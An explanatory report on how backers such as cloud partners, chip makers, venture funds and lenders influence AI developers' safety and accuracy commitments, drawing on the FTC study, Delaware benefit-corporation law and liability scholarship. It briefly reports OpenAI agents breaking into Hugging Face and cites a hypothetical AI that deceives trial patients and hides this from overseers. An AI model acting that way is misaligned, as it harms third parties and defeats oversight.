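# How investors and commercial partners affect the accuracy and safety commitments of AI developers

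## Who pays for AI developers and what they get in return

AI developers are companies that build large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Building and running these models has cost most developers more than they earn, and outsiders have covered the difference. A backer is anyone whose money or computing power a developer depends on: venture funds, cloud companies, chip makers, parent companies, lenders and, since 2026, people who buy shares on a stock exchange.

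Backers of AI developers receive shares, fees and purchase contracts in return, and sometimes a say in decisions. Developers also make public promises about testing their models, restricting some uses and holding back models that look dangerous. A backer's view of those promises depends a good deal on how it makes its money, and its power to influence them depends on the rights in its contract.

### Why developers need outside money

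AI developers pay for computing both to train models and to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Training produces a model from huge quantities of text and other data, and needs thousands of specialised chips running together. Inference needs more chips as the number of customers grows. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, quotes his estimate. It also quotes a cloud company's internal view that the quality of AI systems was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources".

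Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and its operating loss above $8 billion. Sales then grew so fast that in the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to its prospectus (the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public), quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Current losses therefore explain less of the fundraising than they once did. Developers also have to promise payment for chips and data centres years before the customers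 arrive, and suppliers want evidence that they can pay.

### How each backer earns its return

A venture fund buys shares in young private companies and profits when it sells them, either to another investor or after the company lists on an exchange. Its return depends on the sale price, which depends on how much growth buyers expect. Some funds keep their shares and buy more. Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, asked for $5 billion of stock at the company's listing, the largest request in the fund's 20-year history.

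Cloud partners rent computing power to a developer, and they usually also own a stake in it and sell its models, so they earn from it in several ways. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that period (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, citing Microsoft's annual filing). Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and, Reuters calculated, kept about 16 cents of each dollar. All three cloud companies also build their own models, so they compete with the developers they supply and partly own.

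Chip makers want demand for computing to grow, whoever supplies the models. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had just pledged to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. A year later, when Anthropic listed, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of shares, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. Nvidia contributed $10 billion of that. Much of what a chip maker invests this way can come back to it as orders for chips.

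Some AI developers are owned outright by a parent company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and the DeepMind team now builds Gemini. Google earns its return through its own products, including search, where it puts Gemini's answers at the top of the results and has begun to show advertisements beside them. A parent can direct its developer without a contract because it appoints the managers and sets the budget. In 2024, large companies also made deals that stopped short of ownership. Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired its leaders without buying the firm, and Google did the same with Character.AI and Amazon with Adept.

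Public investors began buying shares in AI developers on a large scale in 2026. Elon Musk's conglomerate SpaceX raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic followed in November at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, and its listing and private sales together raised more than $107 billion. Public shareholders profit when the share price rises and can sell on any trading day, so the price gives managers a continuous estimate of what investors think of their decisions. OpenAI postponed its own listing after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face.

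Unlike the other funders, lenders receive only fixed interest and their money back, even if the company triples in size. They therefore have little to gain from a bold launch and a lot to lose from a ruinous lawsuit. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5%. Lenders' caution has a limit, however. Thezvi points out that the stock and the bond would perform identically in a disaster that killed everyone, so neither price gives anyone a reason to avoid that outcome.

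### The instruments

Equity is ownership of shares, which normally carry a claim on the company's value and a vote on how to run it. A company can also issue shares that carry only the claim, so an investor can hold a large stake without much formal influence. After the listing, Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that neither stake has a vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains that the founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes through one special share.

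A convertible note is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares at a preset price. Amazon and Google bought much of their Anthropic stakes this way. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the preset prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the lower price, $1,000 of notes converts into shares that were worth nearly $40,000 at the listing price. Amazon has not converted all of its notes; if it did, it would own 23.8% of the company. Notes also make a developer's accounts hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72 billion reflected the rising value of notes and similar instruments.

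A revenue share gives the backer a percentage of sales. Under an April 2026 agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its product revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) adds that this includes sales through rival cloud services. OpenAI owes the payment whether or not a sale is profitable, so until the payments reach the cap, Microsoft gains from almost anything that brings OpenAI more paying customers.

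Developers also commit to buying a set amount of computing from their investors. FTC staff call this circular spending, because a large part of the investment returns to the investor as revenue. By January 2025, Google had invested a reported $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. One cloud company put the size of the spending commitment first in its internal list of reasons for its partnership. Another judged that if its developer failed, it could resell the hardware or use it itself. Anthropic has since committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft a total of about $250 billion "regardless of actual usage". If a developer with such a commitment delays a model, its income falls but it owes the same amount, which puts pressure on it even if its investors say nothing.

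Exclusivity clauses limit which companies a developer may deal with. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until April 2026. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity today*, OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, but its products go first to Microsoft's Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

A board seat gives its holder a vote on strategy, budgets and the chief executive. An observer seat lets a backer attend board meetings but not vote. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI and gave it up in July 2024 under scrutiny from competition authorities. Before that, the investor Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Consultation rights are weaker still. They let the backer give advice or hear of a decision before the public does, but the developer remains free to decide.

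Conditional funding is money that a backer pays, keeps or converts into debt depending on whether the developer meets a stated condition. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic, up to $33 billion, includes sums tied to milestones. The choice of milestone matters more than the amount, because a revenue target rewards fast selling, whereas a target for passing an outside safety test would reward taking more time over safety. Conditions can also work against the backer. A clause that OpenAI and Microsoft scrapped in April 2026 would have cut off Microsoft's access to new technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence.

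### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Most of these contracts are private. The fullest official account of them comes from the FTC, which in January 2024 demanded documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. It used its power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices without a particular enforcement case in view. Staff worked from material the companies supplied up to September 2024, and the commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to publish the resulting report.

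Staff found that cloud companies' rights to influence developers varied a lot between partnerships. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the developer. One gave the cloud company input on a subject that staff blacked out, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions. The published version rarely identifies which company held which right. It also omits how the partners split revenue, how large the computing discounts were, and what one company wrote about possibly buying its partner. Staff cautioned that companies had used their rights to differing degrees, and that the effects on developers' daily work could also differ.

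Partners came closest to controlling developers' products through parity, meaning equal treatment of the partner's cloud. One cloud company's "core ask" was to offer models and updates at the same time as the developer. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers.

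A parity clause like that affects safety even though nobody wrote it for that purpose. Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to its own users first, watch for misuse, and widen access later. Strict parity would rule that out unless the partner agreed. The developer could still hold the model back from everyone, so parity discourages staged releases much more than outright delay. The unredacted text describes no right for a cloud company to approve, veto or force a release, but the redacted parts could contain one.

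Staff also found that developers shared information freely with their investors. Some investors saw weekly revenue figures, some placed engineers inside the developer, and several obtained access to models and training methods. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". So if OpenAI had decided to stop its work at that time, Microsoft would not necessarily have had to stop too. Under the 2026 terms, OpenAI is phasing out the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products.

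The inquiry was about competition. Its questions to the companies covered contracts, influence over launches and prices, market effects, and dealings with other governments, but not testing, the accuracy of models' answers, or harm to the public. Staff wrote that even a proper analysis of the effect on competition was beyond the scope of the study. Their silence on safety is not a finding that investors have no effect on it.

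The commissioners disagreed about what could be concluded from the results. The chair, Lina Khan, said in the FTC's announcement that the partnerships could create lock-in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI, and expose sensitive information. Two Republican commissioners voted to publish but dissented from the chapter on possible consequences. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip that chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism", arguing that a quick study of three deals could not support forecasts. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, raised a question that staff had not, asking whether contracts between cloud companies and developers might impose design requirements on consumer products. She was worried about restrictions on speech, but such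 contracts could also require stricter or looser safety filters. The published findings do not settle whether any contract has done so.

The sums in the study are now badly out of date, and partners and developers no longer match up one to one. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

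| Partnership | FTC figure, January 2025 | Position in 2026 | Source for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion invested | Stake worth $135 billion; 20% revenue share to 2030, with a cap | The Irish Times |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion invested | $13 billion invested, up to $20 billion more pledged; 14.7% stake | Infobae |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion invested | About $12 billion invested, up to $30 billion more pledged, of which $10 billion bought shares at the listing; 13.7% stake | Infobae |
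| Amazon–OpenAI | None | $50 billion invested; stake of roughly 5% | Insider Monkey |
| Microsoft and Nvidia–Anthropic | None | Up to $15 billion announced | Investor.bg |

Infobae dates Google's extra $10 billion to 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the total the FTC reported in January 2025, so the amount is more reliable than the year. The overlap probably weakens any single cloud company's influence over a developer, because a developer with three suppliers can refuse one of them. It also means the same few firms profit whichever developer gets ahead.

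### Accuracy, safety commitments and reach

People often speak of "responsible" AI as if it were one thing that an investor either supports or opposes. It helps to separate three.

Accuracy is how often a model's answers and its reports of its own work are correct, including how often it flags questions it cannot answer. A cloud partner that sells a model to banks for summarising contracts benefits from accuracy, because a customer who keeps finding mistakes will stop paying. The same partner might see no benefit in the developer's promise to withhold its next model until specialists have checked whether it could help someone make a weapon. The delay costs the partner sales, and the danger falls mostly on people outside the deal.

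Safety commitments are public promises to test, restrict, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. Some backers could want them without caring much about accuracy. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A bondholder who read that news, for example, might well want firm limits on what AI agents may do unsupervised, but care little if the chatbot got a historical date wrong.

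Reach is how many people and organisations can use a product, and for what. Earlier in 2026, it conflicted with a safety commitment in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, but Amodei refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A backer that earns a percentage of every sale had a reason to prefer a contract without those limits, whatever it thought of the models' accuracy.

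These interests differ most over harm to people who are neither owners nor customers of the developer. Customers can stop buying an inaccurate product, but bystanders have no purchases to stop, so their losses affect a backer only through courts, regulators or public anger.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Section 362 of Delaware's company law, as printed in Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021), requires the managers of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits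 all of humanity.

The duty to balance interests is loose. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that Anthropic's directors are safe from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that take all three interests into account, and that the company has warned investors that it may not settle conflicts in their favour. OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security, where its board must consider only the mission and not shareholders' interests. Public benefit status allows directors to turn down money for the sake of the mission but seldom requires them to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could still lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock.

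Enforcement is limited. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but the law requires no independent audit, and the Delaware Code leaves it to the company's charter or bylaws whether the report must be public. Under section 365 in Justia's *2018 Delaware Code* (2018), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the mission against shareholders' money, and only if they hold enough stock, alone or together. Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023) gives the threshold in section 367 as 2% of the shares or, for a company on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million was about 24,100 shares, which a small fund could easily afford. OpenAI has not listed, so the 2% test applies, and at its $852 billion valuation that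 meant about $17 billion of stock. Shareholders who meet the threshold can sue directors for neglecting either the mission or the shareholders' money. Delaware's courts have decided very few such cases. In one, earlier in 2026, a judge ruled that a public benefit corporation up for sale, unlike an ordinary company, need not take the highest reasonable price.

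## The view that backers push developers toward growth and speed

Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but many critics of the AI industry expect them to put profit first. These critics argue that backers want growth, that developers grow faster by releasing models sooner and more widely than their safety staff would like, and that a company dependent on outside funding will eventually give in. An investor can sincerely hope that AI goes well and still prefer the more profitable option at each release.

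Some people who worry about this have worked at the companies. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Chief executives have acknowledged some of the pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, quotes Dario Amodei saying that his company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that a listing could put investors' expectations ahead of safety. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race toward more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

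### Limited losses and outside harm

Much of the argument rests on limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but courts don't normally make them pay the company's debts. If a product does more damage than the company can pay for, the victims bear the rest.

Take a developer worth $100 billion that has just finished training a model. It can release the model now, or spend some months on tests that would find and remove a dangerous flaw. Releasing now earns the owners an extra $5 billion. It also carries a 2% chance of an accident that wipes out the company and does $1 trillion of outside harm, meaning damage to people who are neither owners nor customers. The average cost of a risk is its size multiplied by its chance, which gives these results:

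| | Owners | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings from releasing now | +$5 billion | +$5 billion |
| 2% chance of losing a $100 billion company | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| 2% chance of $1 trillion of outside harm | None | −$20 billion |
| Average result | +$3 billion | −$17 billion |

Owners who care only about their returns should release the model, while the world as a whole would be better off if they waited. The owners break even when the chance of an accident is 5%, because 5% of $100 billion is the $5 billion they gain. The world breaks even at about 0.45%. At any chance between those two figures, a release on average makes money for the owners but leaves the world worse off.

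Much depends on the risk from a release, which nobody can measure well. An executive who honestly puts that risk at one in a thousand will see no conflict between growth and safety, and people who profit from a release have some reason to find low estimates convincing.

The example also simplifies the benefits. Users may gain more from early access than they pay for it, which would shrink the $17 billion loss. But if the $5 billion would otherwise have gone to a rival, the world gains nothing from it and the total loss is $22 billion.

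A bigger company has more to lose, but the rewards tend to grow with the company too. At Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion, a 2% chance of losing everything costs the owners $30 billion on average, so they would be foolish to take that risk for $5 billion. But if an early release were worth 5% of the company's value, as in the example, they would gain $75 billion and still come out $45 billion ahead on average. Whether everyone else also gains depends on how large the accident could be compared with the company. The Covid pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. A 2% chance of harm that large would cost $320 billion on average, and everyone together, including the owners, would lose $275 billion.

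### Why liability changes little

Making the developer pay for the damage would achieve nothing in the example above, because the accident has already destroyed the company. If a court ordered it to pay $1 trillion, there would be nothing to collect, and the owners' average loss would still be $2 billion.

If the accident would instead leave the business intact, the judgment would take the whole $100 billion. The owners would lose $2 billion on average, where they previously risked nothing. They would still be $3 billion better off releasing the model, because no award, however large, can cost them more than the company.

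Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof." Friedman argues that this problem leads AI developers to spend too little on safety, because a firm has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond what it can pay. A high share price offers victims limited protection, because most of a developer's market value is a forecast of future sales. That forecast would collapse after a serious accident, just when victims were seeking compensation.

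Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that a large enough disaster could also leave no working courts to enforce a judgment. He thinks liability can still work if courts charge for the risk before the disaster happens. He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving them, and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which Weil would add as punitive damages of $20 million for each patient.

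Under a rule like that, owners would pay for dangerous releases while the company still had money. But the award in Weil's example is 200 times the patients' actual losses, and he acknowledges that courts resist high multiples and usually require proof of malice or recklessness. The rule also depends on near misses, because if a model's first serious failure is the catastrophic one, there is no earlier case in which a court could charge the company for the risk.

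Friedman's proposal would make the other leading AI firms cover whatever a bankrupt firm could not pay. In the release example, the accident leaves the developer with nothing, so its rivals would together owe the full $1 trillion. Their shareholders would have good reason to ask how carefully the developer had tested its model.

Compulsory insurance, which Weil also suggests, would bring in an underwriter with no stake in the launch. But Anthropic has warned investors in its prospectus, quoted by CBS News, that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In that case, under Weil's rule, the developer could not deploy the model unless investors put up enough spare capital to cover the risk themselves, which would give them a direct interest in the safety tests.

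Ordinary liability still matters for smaller accidents. A company worth $1.5 trillion would have to pay a $1 billion claim in full, so its owners have a financial reason to avoid incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Liability falls short for the largest accidents, where damages could exceed what the company can pay. Those accidents account for most of the expected harm from AI, according to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

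### Why venture funds prefer bold strategies

Every shareholder's losses are limited, but venture funds have an extra reason to favour risk. A fund typically earns most of its profit from one or two companies that return ten or more times the investment. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. If they all follow a cautious plan that doubles the money, the fund ends up with $200 million. If they all follow a bold plan that fails nine times in ten but otherwise returns 30 times the money, the fund ends up with $300 million on average. Each founder, however, has only one company and would be staking nearly everything on a one-in-ten chance.

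In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that funds overcome founders' reluctance to take large risks through an unspoken bargain. Founders agree to take the risks, and in return the fund lets them sell some shares early, leaves them in charge when things go badly and arranges a soft landing if the company fails.

Share terms add to this pressure. Venture funds usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to get their money back first if the company sells for a low price. If a fund pays $50 million for 20% of a company that later sells for $60 million, the fund takes $50 million and leaves the founders and staff $10 million. If the company sells for $1 billion instead, the fund takes its 20% and the others share $800 million. Because founders gain little from a modest sale on these terms, a risky attempt at a much larger one looks more attractive.

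Broughman and Wansley connect the bargain to Uber, WeWork and FTX, where investors failed to restrain founders who misbehaved. Customers, employees and the wider public never agreed to the risk, but they share the harm when it goes badly. The release example is very similar, except that the investor actively encourages the risk.

The theory fits a developer's early years better than its later ones. Amazon and Google, the largest outside shareholders in Anthropic, aren't relying on one success among 20 small investments. Amazon's 14.7% stake was worth about $220 billion at the listing price, so losing it would hurt even Amazon. Preferred stock also usually converts to ordinary shares when a company lists, and so loses its special claim.

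### Growth that investors have already paid for

People who buy shares in a fast-growing company pay for sales it hasn't made yet. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about 27 times its annual sales rate of $14 billion. By June its valuation was $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). By the November listing, quarterly sales had reached $17 billion, nearly five times the February rate. The company was then valued at about $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times annualized sales, so new shareholders were still paying mostly for future growth.

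Each funding round therefore brings in investors who need more growth than the previous group did. A delayed model might matter little to someone who bought at a $380 billion valuation, but it could erase the gains of someone who bought in November. In February, Amodei described the effort as "trying to keep this 10x revenue curve going". For developers that sell chatbots to the public, growth can also mean targets for how much time people spend talking to the chatbots.

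Fixed computing bills add to the pressure to grow. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a sceptical column on the prospectus, puts Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments at roughly $500 billion, including $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of SpaceX, and notes that the total depends on how one counts. HeadTopics' *Anthropic's Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant's Worst Enemy—Itself* gives a broader figure of more than $900 billion owed to suppliers over 19 years, or about $47 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's income is less certain, because many of its customers can cut their spending at any time, and its five biggest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

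Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before a launch, the finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, customer contracts, forecasts and pay. If the board finds that the company can't afford the delay, the safety team won't be allowed to use its power to delay the launch.

Anthropic would probably pass the cash part of the test. It has about $200 billion in the bank, enough to pay the average computing bill for four years without selling anything, and three months of the bill would use about 6% of it. The bills alone can't force Anthropic to rush a model out, though they would put much more pressure on a developer with similar commitments and less cash. A delay would slow Anthropic's growth, which would lower its share price.

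### How a company drifts from its mission

Anthropic and OpenAI anticipated some of this pressure when they wrote their missions into their legal structures. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have explained how such missions can still fade, a process they call amoral drift.

Hart and Zingales's explanation starts with a listed company that stays out of a profitable but harmful line of business. A bidder offers to buy the shares at a higher price, planning to drop the restriction. Many shareholders dislike the harm, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it and they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and drop the restriction themselves. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, so they can drop the restriction even when there is no bidder.

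*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the theory to OpenAI and Anthropic but attributes the threat to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company can't do without. Both companies were private at the time, and the chapter describes the threat from traditional shareholders as "virtually nonexistent".

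A salaried engineer, or a cloud company waiting for payment, normally wants a developer to be stable, as a lender would. Giving them equity reverses this, because they then profit from a bold strategy. Unlike most shareholders, they can also threaten to leave or to cut off computing power. The chapter presents the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when staff and Microsoft helped reinstate the chief executive the board had fired, as a possible case, though it "can only speculate" about what happened.

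Anthropic's listing has closed the takeover route, because the founders' special share gives them the deciding vote, but it has also given staff a public price for their shares every trading day. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, an average of about $44 million each, or at most $17 million if the total includes the founders' stakes.

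Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors would then have reasons to press the company. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price makes founders and employees poorer. Tallarita also describes a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a few months, in which founders and employees side against the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects part of Anthropic's board. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity should reduce their personal interest in the share price, but the promise is voluntary, and a higher price would still mean more money for the causes they support.

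The people most exposed to a bad decision can't enforce the trust. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the holders of the founders' share have separate rights to enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable.

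The chapter considers ways to pay people without creating the problem. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years, and fewer if it had accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and the most serious dangers might take longer than three years to appear. The company could also raise money through low-interest debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission, diluting the existing owners. This conditional funding would reward caution, but few lenders will accept a low return for the sake of a mission, and AI developers need enormous sums.

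Some critics of the listing go further than the evidence allows. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that a listed Anthropic will answer to its shareholders first. Delaware law doesn't require that of a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's public shareholders can't replace its board. The Los Angeles Times column cites Google as a precedent. Google went public with the motto "Don't be evil" and faced federal charges over users' privacy within seven years. But its founders kept control throughout, so the case illustrates at least as well how founders can drift from their principles without shareholders forcing them to.

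### What would count as evidence of pressure

All of this establishes a motive, but it doesn't show that any backer asked a developer to release a model early, or that a developer did so to please one. Some scholars think backers have too little power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard Law School, compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026). They argue that in each case investors supplied the money but did not have the final say over how to balance profit and mission.

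Coxon's account is also weaker evidence against investors than it first appears. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told an interviewer he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what would happen as the race intensified, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no stake in its valuation, but the pressure he described came from rival developers.

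Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave competition between developers or states the joint highest severity score of 24 AI risks. They judged developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public most exposed to them. These findings support the argument about harm to outsiders but provide little evidence about investors, who may finance a race they did not start.

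Direct evidence of pressure would include a message from a backer asking for an earlier launch after the safety team had asked for a later one, a contract that tied a payment to a release date, or money that a backer withheld after a delay. Sharma wants companies to name anyone who overrides a safety pause and to record the reasons before the release. These records would show whether revenue was a recurring reason.

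Comparisons could provide indirect evidence of pressure from backers. If a developer cut its testing time soon after a funding round or just before the end of a quarter, and no rival had launched anything, its backers would be a likely cause. The evidence would be stronger if developers facing the same rivals but funded in different ways behaved differently.

Many of the facts that critics cite, such as quick releases, looser safety policies and resignations, could occur even if backers had no influence. They could come from rivalry, or from founders who believe they must stay at the frontier to have any say in how AI develops. Amodei has said that if Anthropic stayed on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Development can also speed up for purely technical reasons. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as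 fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

A lack of recorded demands wouldn't show that backers have no influence either. Managers who know what their investors want can act on it without being asked, and an outsider would see only the founders' own decision. A developer that gave up sales for safety would be better evidence against the view. Amodei says that Anthropic held back a model earlier in 2026 at some risk to its revenue, though this was before it had public shareholders.

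On the day of the listing, 19 November 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over safety and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Checking this will require knowing how long the company tested its models before and after the listing, and what it did the first time a delay threatened its sales forecast. By early December, it had been trading for only about two weeks.

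## The view that backers gain from accurate and safe products

Many executives and some investors expect careless developers to earn less. They argue that business customers leave unreliable suppliers, that accidents bring lawsuits and regulation, that insurers and lenders charge more for risk, and that good staff prefer a responsible employer. A profit-seeking backer who believed this would want safety tests finished before launch.

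With different numbers, the critics' release example favors waiting. If an early release earns the owners $5 billion but carries a 20% chance that the product proves unreliable and costs them $30 billion, the expected loss of $6 billion exceeds the gain, so they should wait. They would break even at a chance of about 17%. In this version, the owners have reason to wait even though nobody outside the company is harmed and no court intervenes, because they would bear the loss themselves.

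### The commercial case

Anthropic's leaders make this argument most often. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on products, and Dario Amodei says they then found "synergies" between safety research and what companies would pay for. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes him saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company toward Anthropic because they considered its model more secure.

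Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, compares publishing a model's failures to a carmaker releasing crash-test footage. The footage looks alarming, but people may be more likely to buy the car once they learn that the carmaker fixed the problem. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She expects companies that build their daily work around a reliable model to reject less reliable ones, which would set a minimum standard for the market. She also credits the company's mission with helping it keep staff.

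In September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that slower releases of advanced models would not undermine the company's revenue growth, because "the amount of intelligence that's available in the world is massive" already, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If she is right, a 90-day delay would do much less damage than the critics suppose. OpenAI was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion, so she had a reason to reassure investors.

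Chip makers and cloud companies might even profit from developers' caution, because their income depends on how much computing power developers use, almost regardless of the purpose. Jordan Nanos of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argues in Marketplace's *What could slowing the AI frontier mean for the economy?* (2026) that more spending on AI security could raise demand for computing power.

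Some investor groups warn that carelessness with AI can harm companies. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026), written for institutions such as pension funds, lists legal, operational, reputational and regulatory risks for companies that use AI without proper oversight. OpenAI has since faced several of these problems. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued the company, and it postponed its listing.

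Most of the evidence that customers pay for safety comes from people who sell the models. In the figures Kahn cites, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from selling other businesses access to its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI, although OpenAI was a much larger company. But Claude was also better at writing code, and the design company Figma chose it for that reason. Sales figures can't distinguish customers who wanted a safe model from those who wanted one that was good at coding. Price matters too, and an IBM executive told Kahn that a product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive.

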